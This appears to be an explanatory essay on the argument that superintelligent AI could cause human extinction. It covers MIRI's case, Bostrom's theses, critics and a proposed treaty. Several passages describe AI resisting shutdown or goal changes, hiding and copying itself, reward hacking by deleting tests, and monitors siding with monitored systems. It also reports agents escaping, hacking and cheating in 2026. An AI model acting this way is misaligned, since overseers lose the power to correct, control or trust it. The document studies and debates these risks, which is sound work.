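# The Argument That Advanced AI Could Cause Human Extinction

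## What the extinction argument claims and where it came from

The AI extinction argument holds that AI systems far more capable than people would escape human control, and that everyone could die as a result. The systems could kill people without hating them, because people stood in the way of some other goal or occupied something useful, and nobody would be able to intervene. Those who accept the argument differ in how confident they are. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, are among the most confident. In MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the case for general readers, they put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

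The argument has five steps:

1. AI will come to surpass people by a wide margin at nearly all mental work.
2. The systems will pursue goals: they will keep steering events toward particular outcomes, even when obstacles appear.
3. Those goals will not be ours.
4. People will be unable to correct the systems or stop them.
5. Everyone will die.

Rejecting any one step blocks the conclusion. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability doesn't need to go on to consider its goals. A reader who accepts every step except the claim that humans die out may still expect machines to run the world, but without human extinction.

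Doubts also compound along the chain. If a reader gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% a step the result is 77%, and at 50% it is 3%. So two people who differ only moderately about each step can end up very far apart on the conclusion. Pessimists, meaning those who argue that extinction from AI is likely, or likely unless the present course changes, reply that the later steps deserve high probabilities because the earlier ones, if they hold, make them much more likely. They argue, for example, that a system that outclassed people at strategy would be hard to stop for that reason.

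### The terms of the debate

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish superintelligence from *artificial general intelligence*, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. Many pessimists expect AI to advance quickly from general intelligence to superintelligence through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by improving their successors. For instance, one system might find a better way to train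 AI, and the resulting system might find a better way still.

As MIRI uses the term, an AI system has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. The system doesn't need to have desires, though the word "goal" can misleadingly suggest them. The chess engine Stockfish has a goal in this sense because when an opponent blocks its plan, it switches to another that also leads toward checkmate.

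*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is *misaligned*. If a company tries to build an honest adviser but ends up with one that flatters its users, the adviser is misaligned, though not necessarily dangerous.

Two further claims support the middle of the argument, and *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave both their standard form. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate digits of pi, for example. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Under this narrow definition, the thesis can hold even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would obey, because a system might plan superbly and still lack the faculty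 needed to grasp them.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If it is true, a machine would not necessarily be kind just because it was clever, but the thesis leaves open which goals real systems will have. Bostrom thinks a machine that cares only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. The extinction argument needs this further claim, or something like it, in addition to the orthogonality thesis.

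The other claim is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that most final goals give a system reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference. A machine built to calculate pi, for example, will get further if nobody switches it off and it has more computers. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Even a system with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

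Bostrom qualifies the argument in ways that popular versions tend to omit. Expansion may not be worthwhile where resources are hard to acquire or rivals of similar power already hold them. In some cases a system would have reason to change its own goals, for instance to make its promises believable to others. Other considerations can also outweigh a reason to seek power. Bostrom worries, however, that a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people only while cooperation produced more digits, and stop as soon as it calculated that destroying humanity would produce more. To do this, it would only have to give human welfare no weight, as a chess program gives no weight to its opponent's enjoyment of the game.

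The possible outcomes also need separate names. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system, perhaps because it has copied itself onto computers in dozens of countries. *AI takeover* means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, whether or not people die. They could, for example, control armies and power grids while people went on living. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. An engineered disease that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not in itself be a takeover, and it would not be extinction because more than seven billion people would survive.

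Public debate often conflates loss of control over AI with human extinction. Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, mentions extinction in its headline but quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which stops short of extinction. Rendall and colleagues are more careful, treating loss of control as something that could endanger human survival. The common term *existential risk* adds to the confusion. MIRI defines it as the risk of human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", so an estimate of existential risk is not necessarily an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

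### How developers train a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how the weights get their values. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The developers then run the model on a huge body of data, typically text, and the model's task is to predict what comes next. After each attempt, an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct answer more probable. After billions of repetitions, the model gives intelligent outputs. In further training, people rate the model's answers or a program checks whether its code runs, and the same kind of adjustment makes high-scoring behavior more common.

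The developers choose the data, the scoring and the adjustment procedure. They do not write the goals in by hand, and they cannot yet identify them by examining the finished weights. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind this method, compared designing the learning algorithm to "designing the principle of evolution". Two models with very different inner workings get the same score if they behave the same way during training.

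This leaves room for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding model might delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. This explains why pessimists doubt that good behavior in training shows that a model has good goals, and why their critics respond with evidence about what training produces in practice. It doesn't prove that training gives models bad goals.

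### From Good's paper to the front pages

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing breaking German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also thought that if anyone could build a machine with average human intellect, doubling the spending might be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

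The weak point is the assumption that better designs will keep producing better machines quickly. Building chip factories and running experiments both take time. Rendall and colleagues describe feedback through software, chip quality and chip manufacturing capacity, and they think AI coding agents arguably show that the software feedback is beginning. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

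Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and did not write the paper as a warning. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers usually leave out this opening. They also cut short Good's best-known sentence, that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, by dropping his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

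By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an IEEE Computer Society award, which Barrat obtained from Good's longtime assistant, Good wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction". His reason was that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Good had said little about what goals such machines would have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, made that the central question in essays of the 2000s. One essay, from 2008, describes old science fiction magazine covers on which bug-eyed aliens carry off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and apparently assumed that aliens would too. Bostrom quotes the passage as a warning against assuming that any mind must have motives like ours. The warning also applies to the film plot in which machines resent their makers. Also in 2008, the computer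 scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives", such as self-preservation, unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom based the two theses of 2012 partly on this work, and in 2014 he made the full case in the book *Superintelligence*, which brought it to many more readers.

In May 2023, prominent scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta had not signed. The statement is limited evidence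 for the argument because it gives no probability and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign it in good conscience. It did show that people who build these systems were willing to use the word "extinction" in public.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its conclusion, in September 2025. The subject returned to the news a year later when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). About a week after that, The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn 156 million views.

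### How often speakers make the argument

Some people who publicly worry about AI are worried about things other than extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and technology executives. Language models first summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately split each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, adding premises the speaker had left unstated. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. This process yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

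The models then grouped chains of reasoning that relied on the same mechanism. The most common mechanism on the pessimistic side was misaligned superintelligence, with 14 chains from 12 speakers. In this reasoning, AI systems become vastly more capable, pursue goals that do not match human welfare, and develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Because most possible goals have no place for humans, the systems override or displace humanity. A separate mechanism, the intelligence gap, appeared in 6 chains from 4 speakers. Under this mechanism, people cannot control a vastly more intelligent entity, negotiate with it or contest its power, because it can predict and exploit less intelligent beings.

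The five-step argument draws on both the misalignment chain, which is mostly about the AI's goals, and the intelligence-gap chain, which is mostly about why people could not control it. The first ends in "extinction or catastrophic harm" and the second in manipulation, abuse and "catastrophic outcomes", so neither concludes specifically that humans would go extinct. Misalignment accounts for about an eighth of the 115 chains in the pessimistic mechanisms. Other speakers worried that technology in general was advancing faster than human wisdom (11 chains), or that a few states or companies would use AI to control everyone else (7 chains).

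These counts measure how often guests on one podcast voiced an argument, which does not show whether it is sound. The extraction looks reasonably reliable, since two doctoral students checked 200 chains drawn from 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries that language models had written, so the check would not catch anything the summaries had missed.

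Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked for points where both could not be right. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear once another was settled. Of the remaining disagreements in the existential-risk debate, 40% were about what causes what, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Another 19% were about present facts, although these made up 39% of the premises. One pair consisted of chains from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers the catastrophic scenarios overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

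## Yudkowsky and Soares: why they expect superintelligence to kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't think current chatbots could do this, and they don't say when a system that could will arrive, but they expect somebody to build one eventually. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare (Kraus, 2025), they point out that AI companies are trying to build one, that AI can speed up the research, and that no law of physics keeps machines below human ability. MIRI adds that human brains couldn't evolve to be much larger because babies have to fit through the birth canal, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

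Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an earlier statement of the case that MIRI hosts in a revised version, Yudkowsky says we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but we don't have one. He also sets a very low bar for success. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count alignment as solved if there were any survivors.

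### AI systems are grown, not designed

When ordinary software goes wrong, a programmer can find the lines of code responsible and change them. Nobody wrote the weights of a language model, so it has no such lines. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. They compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave.

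Soares gives some examples in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview on Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. When a version of ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI told it to stop, using the standing instructions it reads before every conversation. Soares says this largely didn't work. When Elon Musk thought his company's chatbot Grok was too "woke", retraining produced a version that called itself Hitler.

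Soares also points to how chatbots treat people who show signs of psychosis. When asked what to tell such a person, a chatbot will recommend getting some sleep, but in practice chatbots have sometimes encouraged the delusions. So a model can know the right way to behave, in the sense of being able to describe it, without behaving that way.

Greenberg objected that models became much better behaved between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that we would see this improvement whether the models cared about what their makers want or about something odd that has so far coincided with it. On this view, good behavior in training doesn't favor either explanation, and the only useful evidence comes from cases where the two goals would lead to different behavior. He thinks the models' strange failures are evidence of odd goals. He is right that behavior which training directly rewards is weak evidence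 about a model's goals. But if strange failures outside training are evidence for odd goals, then a fall in the number of such failures should be evidence against them.

MIRI distinguishes the problem of choosing a safe goal from that of getting any chosen goal into an AI system. Stories about genies who grant wishes too literally illustrate the first problem. MIRI considers the second more basic, because developers are nowhere near being able to "make wishes" at all. Training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. MIRI therefore expects systems to end up with goals that overlapped with the developers' aims only during training, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible.

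According to Kraus, the book argues that better tools for reading the weights would not be enough, because spotting a problem inside a model doesn't give anyone a way to fix it. MIRI also doubts that there is a separate "badness" circuit to remove, because the skills that make a system dangerous are the same ones that make it useful, and what looks like power-seeking in one setting would pass for "good hustle" in another.

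### Why solving long problems means pursuing goals

A system with odd goals is a threat only if it acts on them. MIRI uses the chess engine Stockfish to illustrate how it would do so. If you attack its queen, Stockfish may move the queen, defend it, or give it up because the sacrifice leads to checkmate five moves later. Whatever you do, it keeps trying to win and changes its moves as needed. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page of the book's online supplement, says that a system that behaves like this "wants" something, whether or not it has feelings.

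MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing" as behaving as if one wants something. Suppose an AI system has to spend two years building a bridge. Suppliers will go bankrupt, a flood will wash away the scaffolding, and the city will change the route, so no plan written on the first day will work unchanged. To finish, the system must notice obstacles, find ways around them, and keep going. A system that does this will look as if it wants the bridge built. Training that rewards finished bridges will favor such systems, and companies will pay for them because they are useful.

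MIRI's prediction that AI's goal-directed behavior and its skill at long projects would grow together has held up fairly well. MIRI's early evidence was that ChatGPT didn't seem to have goals and was also bad at long projects. OpenAI's later o1 model planned further ahead and was more tenacious. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a retrospective by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), describes agents that took over hours-long programming tasks in 2025. It also reports that in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, hacked other companies, and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

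MIRI argues that an AI's persistence is dangerous because it wouldn't stop whenever people wanted it to. Its example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A wall or a person in its path is an obstacle. Being shut down is also an obstacle, because the AI can't push the ball while it is off. So is being given a new goal, such as painting the ball, because the ball would then probably never reach the top. To resist, the AI only needs to compare how likely the ball is to reach the top in each case, which doesn't require a survival instinct or any resentment of its makers.

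In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for a system that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to bring about its own shutdown. For example, if a system gets points for its outcomes and shutdown earns slightly fewer than carrying on, the system has a reason to prevent shutdown. If shutdown earns slightly more, it has a reason to provoke people into pressing the shutdown button.

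The obstacle argument assumes that the system's goal concerns only how the world ends up. If the goal is to move the ball up the hill unless someone says stop, then being told to stop isn't an obstacle. Stockfish doesn't resist when its user closes the program, because it plans only over moves on the chessboard. MIRI would answer that a system planning in the real world will take its users into account, and that nobody knows how to reliably give it the "unless someone says stop" goal. So the obstacle argument depends on the earlier argument about training. The 2026 incidents show that agents will sometimes bypass people to get a result, but cheating on an assigned task doesn't show that an agent has a lasting goal it would defend against its developers.

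### Predicting the end but not the path

You can predict that Stockfish will beat you at chess even though you can't predict its next move. If you could, you would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of prediction about superintelligence, without trying to guess what it would want. MIRI compares such a guess to predicting in advance that evolution would produce creatures that enjoy slapstick comedy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the supplement, that much of a superintelligence's behavior would still be predictable, just as drivers with different destinations all stop for fuel.

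Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, besides pursuing the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, such as survival, a superintelligence would want to avoid sharing resources with another one. People might build a rival at any time, so the first superintelligence might have to act early. It would favor fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. It would probably hide what it was doing while it copied itself to places people didn't know about and built its own factories and power supplies. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also in the supplement, adds that such a machine would not be acting this way because it misunderstood its orders.

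MIRI also argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would leave no room for people, so most of the "lottery tickets" humanity could draw are losing ones. Not knowing which ticket we will draw doesn't make our chances even, just as someone with a lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning because they will either win or lose.

You can often predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. If you open a bottle of perfume in a closed room, you can't say where any molecule will go, but you know the smell will spread. This works because nearly all arrangements of the molecules are spread out, and nothing pushes the molecules toward the few that aren't. The lottery argument similarly requires that nothing push AIs toward rare goals, but developers don't draw goals at random. They reward some behavior and throw away models that do badly. Goals that are rare among all possible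 goals could therefore be common among the ones that training produces, and we can't find out whether they are by counting possible goals.

We can predict that Stockfish will beat a human at chess because we know that it is trying to win and that its win is our loss. We have also seen it beat everyone, and the two sides start level. A grandmaster would beat Stockfish if it began without its queen and rooks, and an AI system would similarly start at a disadvantage, because people control the world's armies, factories and power plants. People and an AI system might also have aims that both could achieve.

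Yudkowsky and Soares intend their argument about resources and rivals to show that an AI would come into conflict with people whatever it wanted. In the supplement, they apply it to open-ended preferences, meaning those that more resources always help to satisfy. They write "almost any goal" rather than "any goal" because a superintelligence that cared deeply about people is possible. So the prediction holds if three conditions are met, each of which needs its own argument: the system has at least one open-ended preference, gives human welfare almost no weight, and is too powerful for people to stop. If all three are met, the details of its goals and plans hardly matter, and our ignorance of them should not reassure us.

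### Why MIRI's leaders put extinction above 90%

MIRI puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. This figure already accounts for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. To reach 90%, a person has to give each of the extinction argument's five steps a probability of about 98%, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky gave a higher figure when he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

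In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that almost all of the difficulty lies in making a superintelligence anything less than certain to kill everyone, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. Middling risks are unlikely on this view, because the risk depends on whether people learn how to aim a superintelligence. His estimate is therefore mostly a judgment about whether they will learn in time, rather than the product of five separate guesses. He is confident that they won't, partly because they would have to succeed on the first dangerous attempt.

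MIRI bases this pessimism largely on the state of the field. It has worked on the problem for two decades and considers it nowhere near solved. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and said it had no solution yet. Ten months later, after a wave of resignations, OpenAI disbanded the team. The disbanding is good evidence that OpenAI gave the work low priority, but weaker evidence about how hard the work is.

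Other people who take the argument seriously give lower numbers. Hinton has said that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, though in April 2024 he put his own estimate of the existential risk above 50%. Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%. These figures aren't based on measurement, and they differ mainly because people trust the same few arguments to different degrees.

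### Why they ask for a worldwide halt

MIRI thinks that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, that finding out could take several generations of researchers, and that even a well-funded crash program would fail. Whoever ran the program would need to recognize the few experts with sound ideas, in a field where many people have reasons to oversell their own. It also wouldn't be enough for one company to be careful, because a less careful one could build the system instead.

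Yudkowsky was already making the point about less careful rivals in 2022, when he was also pessimistic about a halt. He wrote that an agreement among the big players would only buy time unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a plan that goes a long way toward such a worldwide stop. It includes the full text of a draft treaty.

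The United States and China would lead an international coalition that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI model. The limits are measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

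The plan also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues say they regret. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall to a hundredth in a little over four years, and a developer could then match one of today's banned 10²⁴-operation runs with a run that needed no approval. The halt would end only when conditions were much safer, for example when alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed that their methods worked.

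Scher and colleagues argue against having AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones might not be safe to use. They concede that the approach might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty would be justified even if the chance of extinction were 10% rather than 90%, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. That comparison leaves out the downsides of a halt, which they acknowledge would mean giving up useful AI, hurting markets, ending the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They estimate that a US pause without China would gain only about six months, so the treaty has to be enforced everywhere. In the book,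 Yudkowsky and Soares say the coalition should bomb a rogue state's data centers even if that state threatens nuclear war. A reader who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has to weigh that danger too. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

### Objections to the case as a whole

Kraus thinks the book's argument depends on questions nobody can yet answer, including how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, all areas where small mistakes can be fatal. Kraus replies that analogies can mislead, especially about a technology without precedent. Developers can also pause training, test a model and change it, none of which evolution could do. He thinks near-future AI systems might be good enough to help with alignment research and still be safe enough to use.

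Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If that were permanently true, a halt would be pointless too, because nobody would ever know when to end it, so they must mean that people can't tell yet. The book does suggest using the halt to make people more intelligent and then having them work on the problem.

Kraus also doubts that a misaligned system would necessarily win, since companies could tighten their security and use cheap AI models to monitor more powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the monitoring models to side with the systems they monitor, because people won't know how to align the monitoring models either. This reply again assumes that alignment is very hard, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

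Another open question is whether earlier harms would prompt people to act before superintelligence arrives. In the book's takeover story, the AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. Kraus finds this implausible and expects job losses, scams and accidents to alarm people first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus was right that there would be visible trouble before superintelligence, since agents escaped at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. But Yudkowsky and colleagues say OpenAI's first announcements made the incident look much less serious than it was, which is the kind of response they had feared.

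Some readers complain that the book is too abstract. It says little about how companies actually make their models safe, and it supports its central claim about goals mainly with analogies. The online supplement and *The Problem* partly address this complaint. MIRI argues, for instance, that training on human ratings will fail once people can no longer judge the answers. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a related complaint in the title of their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. No test on a weak system could refute a prediction about a superintelligence, particularly if Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned system to behave well until it can win. Some of their premises are easier to check, since researchers can test whether more capable agents resist shutdown more often,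 or whether good behavior carries over to situations unlike training.

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of the argument but puts the risk below 25%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he defends Yudkowsky and Soares against the charge that they chain too many uncertain steps together. He says it is hard to choose sensible probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within a decade. He mainly criticizes their takeover story, in which an invented technique suddenly makes one AI far more capable. Alexander expects many competing systems to improve over several years. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more moderate people because they expect a sudden jump, they should spend more time arguing for it.

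*The Problem* has drawn the same objection. MIRI writes there that AI vastly outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Its best example is Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Readers have pointed out that progress is usually slower. Chess programs, for example, existed for about four decades before one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If AI systems spend even a few years near human level, they could do safety research, guard other systems and make the danger obvious to governments. MIRI would then have to explain why none of that would be enough.

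Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that some problems may appear only when a system could actually defeat its makers. That moment will come sooner or later, even if progress is slow. This shows that the situation will change at some point, but not that the methods people have developed by then will stop working. Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a sharp divide between before and after.

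Experts still disagree about how fast AI will advance. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't very important, because either chance is high enough that the world needs a plan. Slower progress would be a good reason to doubt MIRI's 90% estimate, but a weaker reason to oppose the treaty, which Scher and colleagues would want even if the chance were 10%.

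## Sam Harris and the comparison with ants

In a 14-minute TED talk in 2016, years before ChatGPT, the neuroscientist and podcast host Sam Harris described much the same fear as Yudkowsky and Soares. They explain at length how training could give an AI system the wrong goals, but Harris hardly mentioned training. He asked his audience to grant three assumptions about intelligence and then to think about how people treat ants. Writers and broadcasters still use the ant comparison to explain how a machine could kill people without hating them.

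### The 2016 talk

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris describes two doors. Behind the first, people permanently stop improving their computers. He thinks intelligence is too valuable for people ever to choose this, so only a full-scale nuclear war or something equally bad could cause it. Behind the second, machines keep getting better until they are smarter than we are and begin to improve themselves, which sets off Good's intelligence explosion.

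Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, Harris says, has to reject one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence comes from physical systems, such as brains, that process information.
2. People will keep making their machines more intelligent.
3. Humans are probably nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

Brains are made of ordinary atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects, so Harris sees no reason why machines couldn't. He expects people to keep improving machines because they want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, and a better understanding of the economy and the climate. His "crucial insight" is that humans are probably not near the peak of intelligence. He describes a line of increasing intelligence that runs from a chicken to ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he counts among the smartest people who ever lived. Harris thinks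 the line very likely extends far past von Neumann, and that machines smarter than us would explore the part we can't imagine and think much faster than we do.

He then answers people who say that all this is 50 or 100 years away. He borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens send a message that they will land on Earth in 50 years. People would not wait 45 years to start preparing. To those who hope to connect the machines to our brains, Harris replies that building a superintelligence is probably easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to join our minds to it, and that companies in a race will do the easier thing first.

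Harris ends by asking for something like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The project would work out how to avoid an arms race and how to align superintelligence with human interests. It wouldn't be meant to build superintelligence, which he thinks people will inevitably do anyway. He thinks we may get only one chance to set the system up correctly. His request is much milder than the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

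### What the three assumptions leave open

If the assumptions are true, they support the first of the extinction argument's five steps, that AI will far surpass people, but they don't quite establish it. Progress can go on forever without reaching a given point, so Harris is wrong to say that "the rate of progress doesn't matter" because any progress will get us there if we keep going. Suppose human ability is 100 on some scale and the best machine is at 60. If the machine gains 10 points this year and half as much each year after that, its gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never stop, but they never add up to more than 20, so it never passes 80.

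The claim that we are far from the peak of possible intelligence doesn't fix this, because a particular way of building machines could run out of improvements long before it reached physical limits. Sam Harris also needs to assume that the gains won't shrink too fast. There is good evidence for this assumption. In an April 2026 episode of his podcast, Making Sense (2026), his guest Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, described an Anthropic model that had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Machines already beat experts at work like this, so it is hard to believe that they will plateau below human ability.

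Harris is right that saying superintelligence is a long way off doesn't answer the claim that it's coming. But the rate of progress affects whether people survive, because it determines how long they have to prepare. If making superintelligence safe takes 30 years of research, its arrival in 50 years would leave enough time, but its arrival in 10 would not. Harris half concedes this in the talk when he says that nobody knows how long the safety work will take. In 2026 he was still puzzled that Geoffrey Hinton had become alarmed only when AI arrived sooner than expected, which Harris called a "non sequitur". Hinton's reaction makes sense if he used to think there was time to solve the problem and then changed his mind.

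The larger gap is that none of the three assumptions is about goals. A machine could be as far beyond von Neumann in intelligence as he was beyond a chicken and still do what we ask. Harris says that "the slightest divergence" between its goals and ours could destroy us, but he doesn't argue for this in the talk. People's goals often diverge slightly, and they mostly live together peacefully. He would answer that people are roughly equal in power. He uses ants to show what happens when one side is far more competent than the other.

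### What Harris has said since

Harris has kept returning to the subject, and his view has changed little. In the Making Sense episode *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), he told Yudkowsky and Soares that his biggest surprise about safety was that companies put new models in front of millions of people almost as soon as the models were useful. Yudkowsky used to imagine that a laboratory would keep its most powerful AI cut off from the internet while researchers argued about whether to let it out. Yudkowsky answered that he could never have convinced anyone in advance that companies would be so careless, so he had argued that even careful companies would fail, since a clever enough system could talk its keepers into releasing it.

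A few weeks later Harris played his listeners the first episode of a documentary series, Making Sense's *The Last Invention* (2025), in which he compares our position to walking a tightrope with only one attempt. He thinks we are racing out onto the rope in the most chaotic way possible. The reporter Andy Mills counts Harris among the "Scouts", which fits what Harris asked for in 2016. Mills uses the name for people who are about as worried as those who want a ban, but who doubt that anyone can stop AI and so want society to prepare.

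In the April 2026 conversation on Making Sense, Harris gave the argument about goals that the talk had lacked. He said there are more ways to build an unaligned superintelligence than an aligned one, so we are unlikely to end up with an aligned one by luck. This is MIRI's lottery argument, and it has the same weakness, since developers don't pick systems at random. Harris also said that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might now be the best case, because only something terrifying would make China and the United States cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about this, since they doubt that people respond well to shocks.

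### The comparison as an argument

Harris points out that we don't hate ants. We step over them on the sidewalk and sometimes take care not to hurt them. But when they seriously conflict with one of our goals, such as constructing a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He worries that machines will treat us with similar disregard, whether or not they are conscious.

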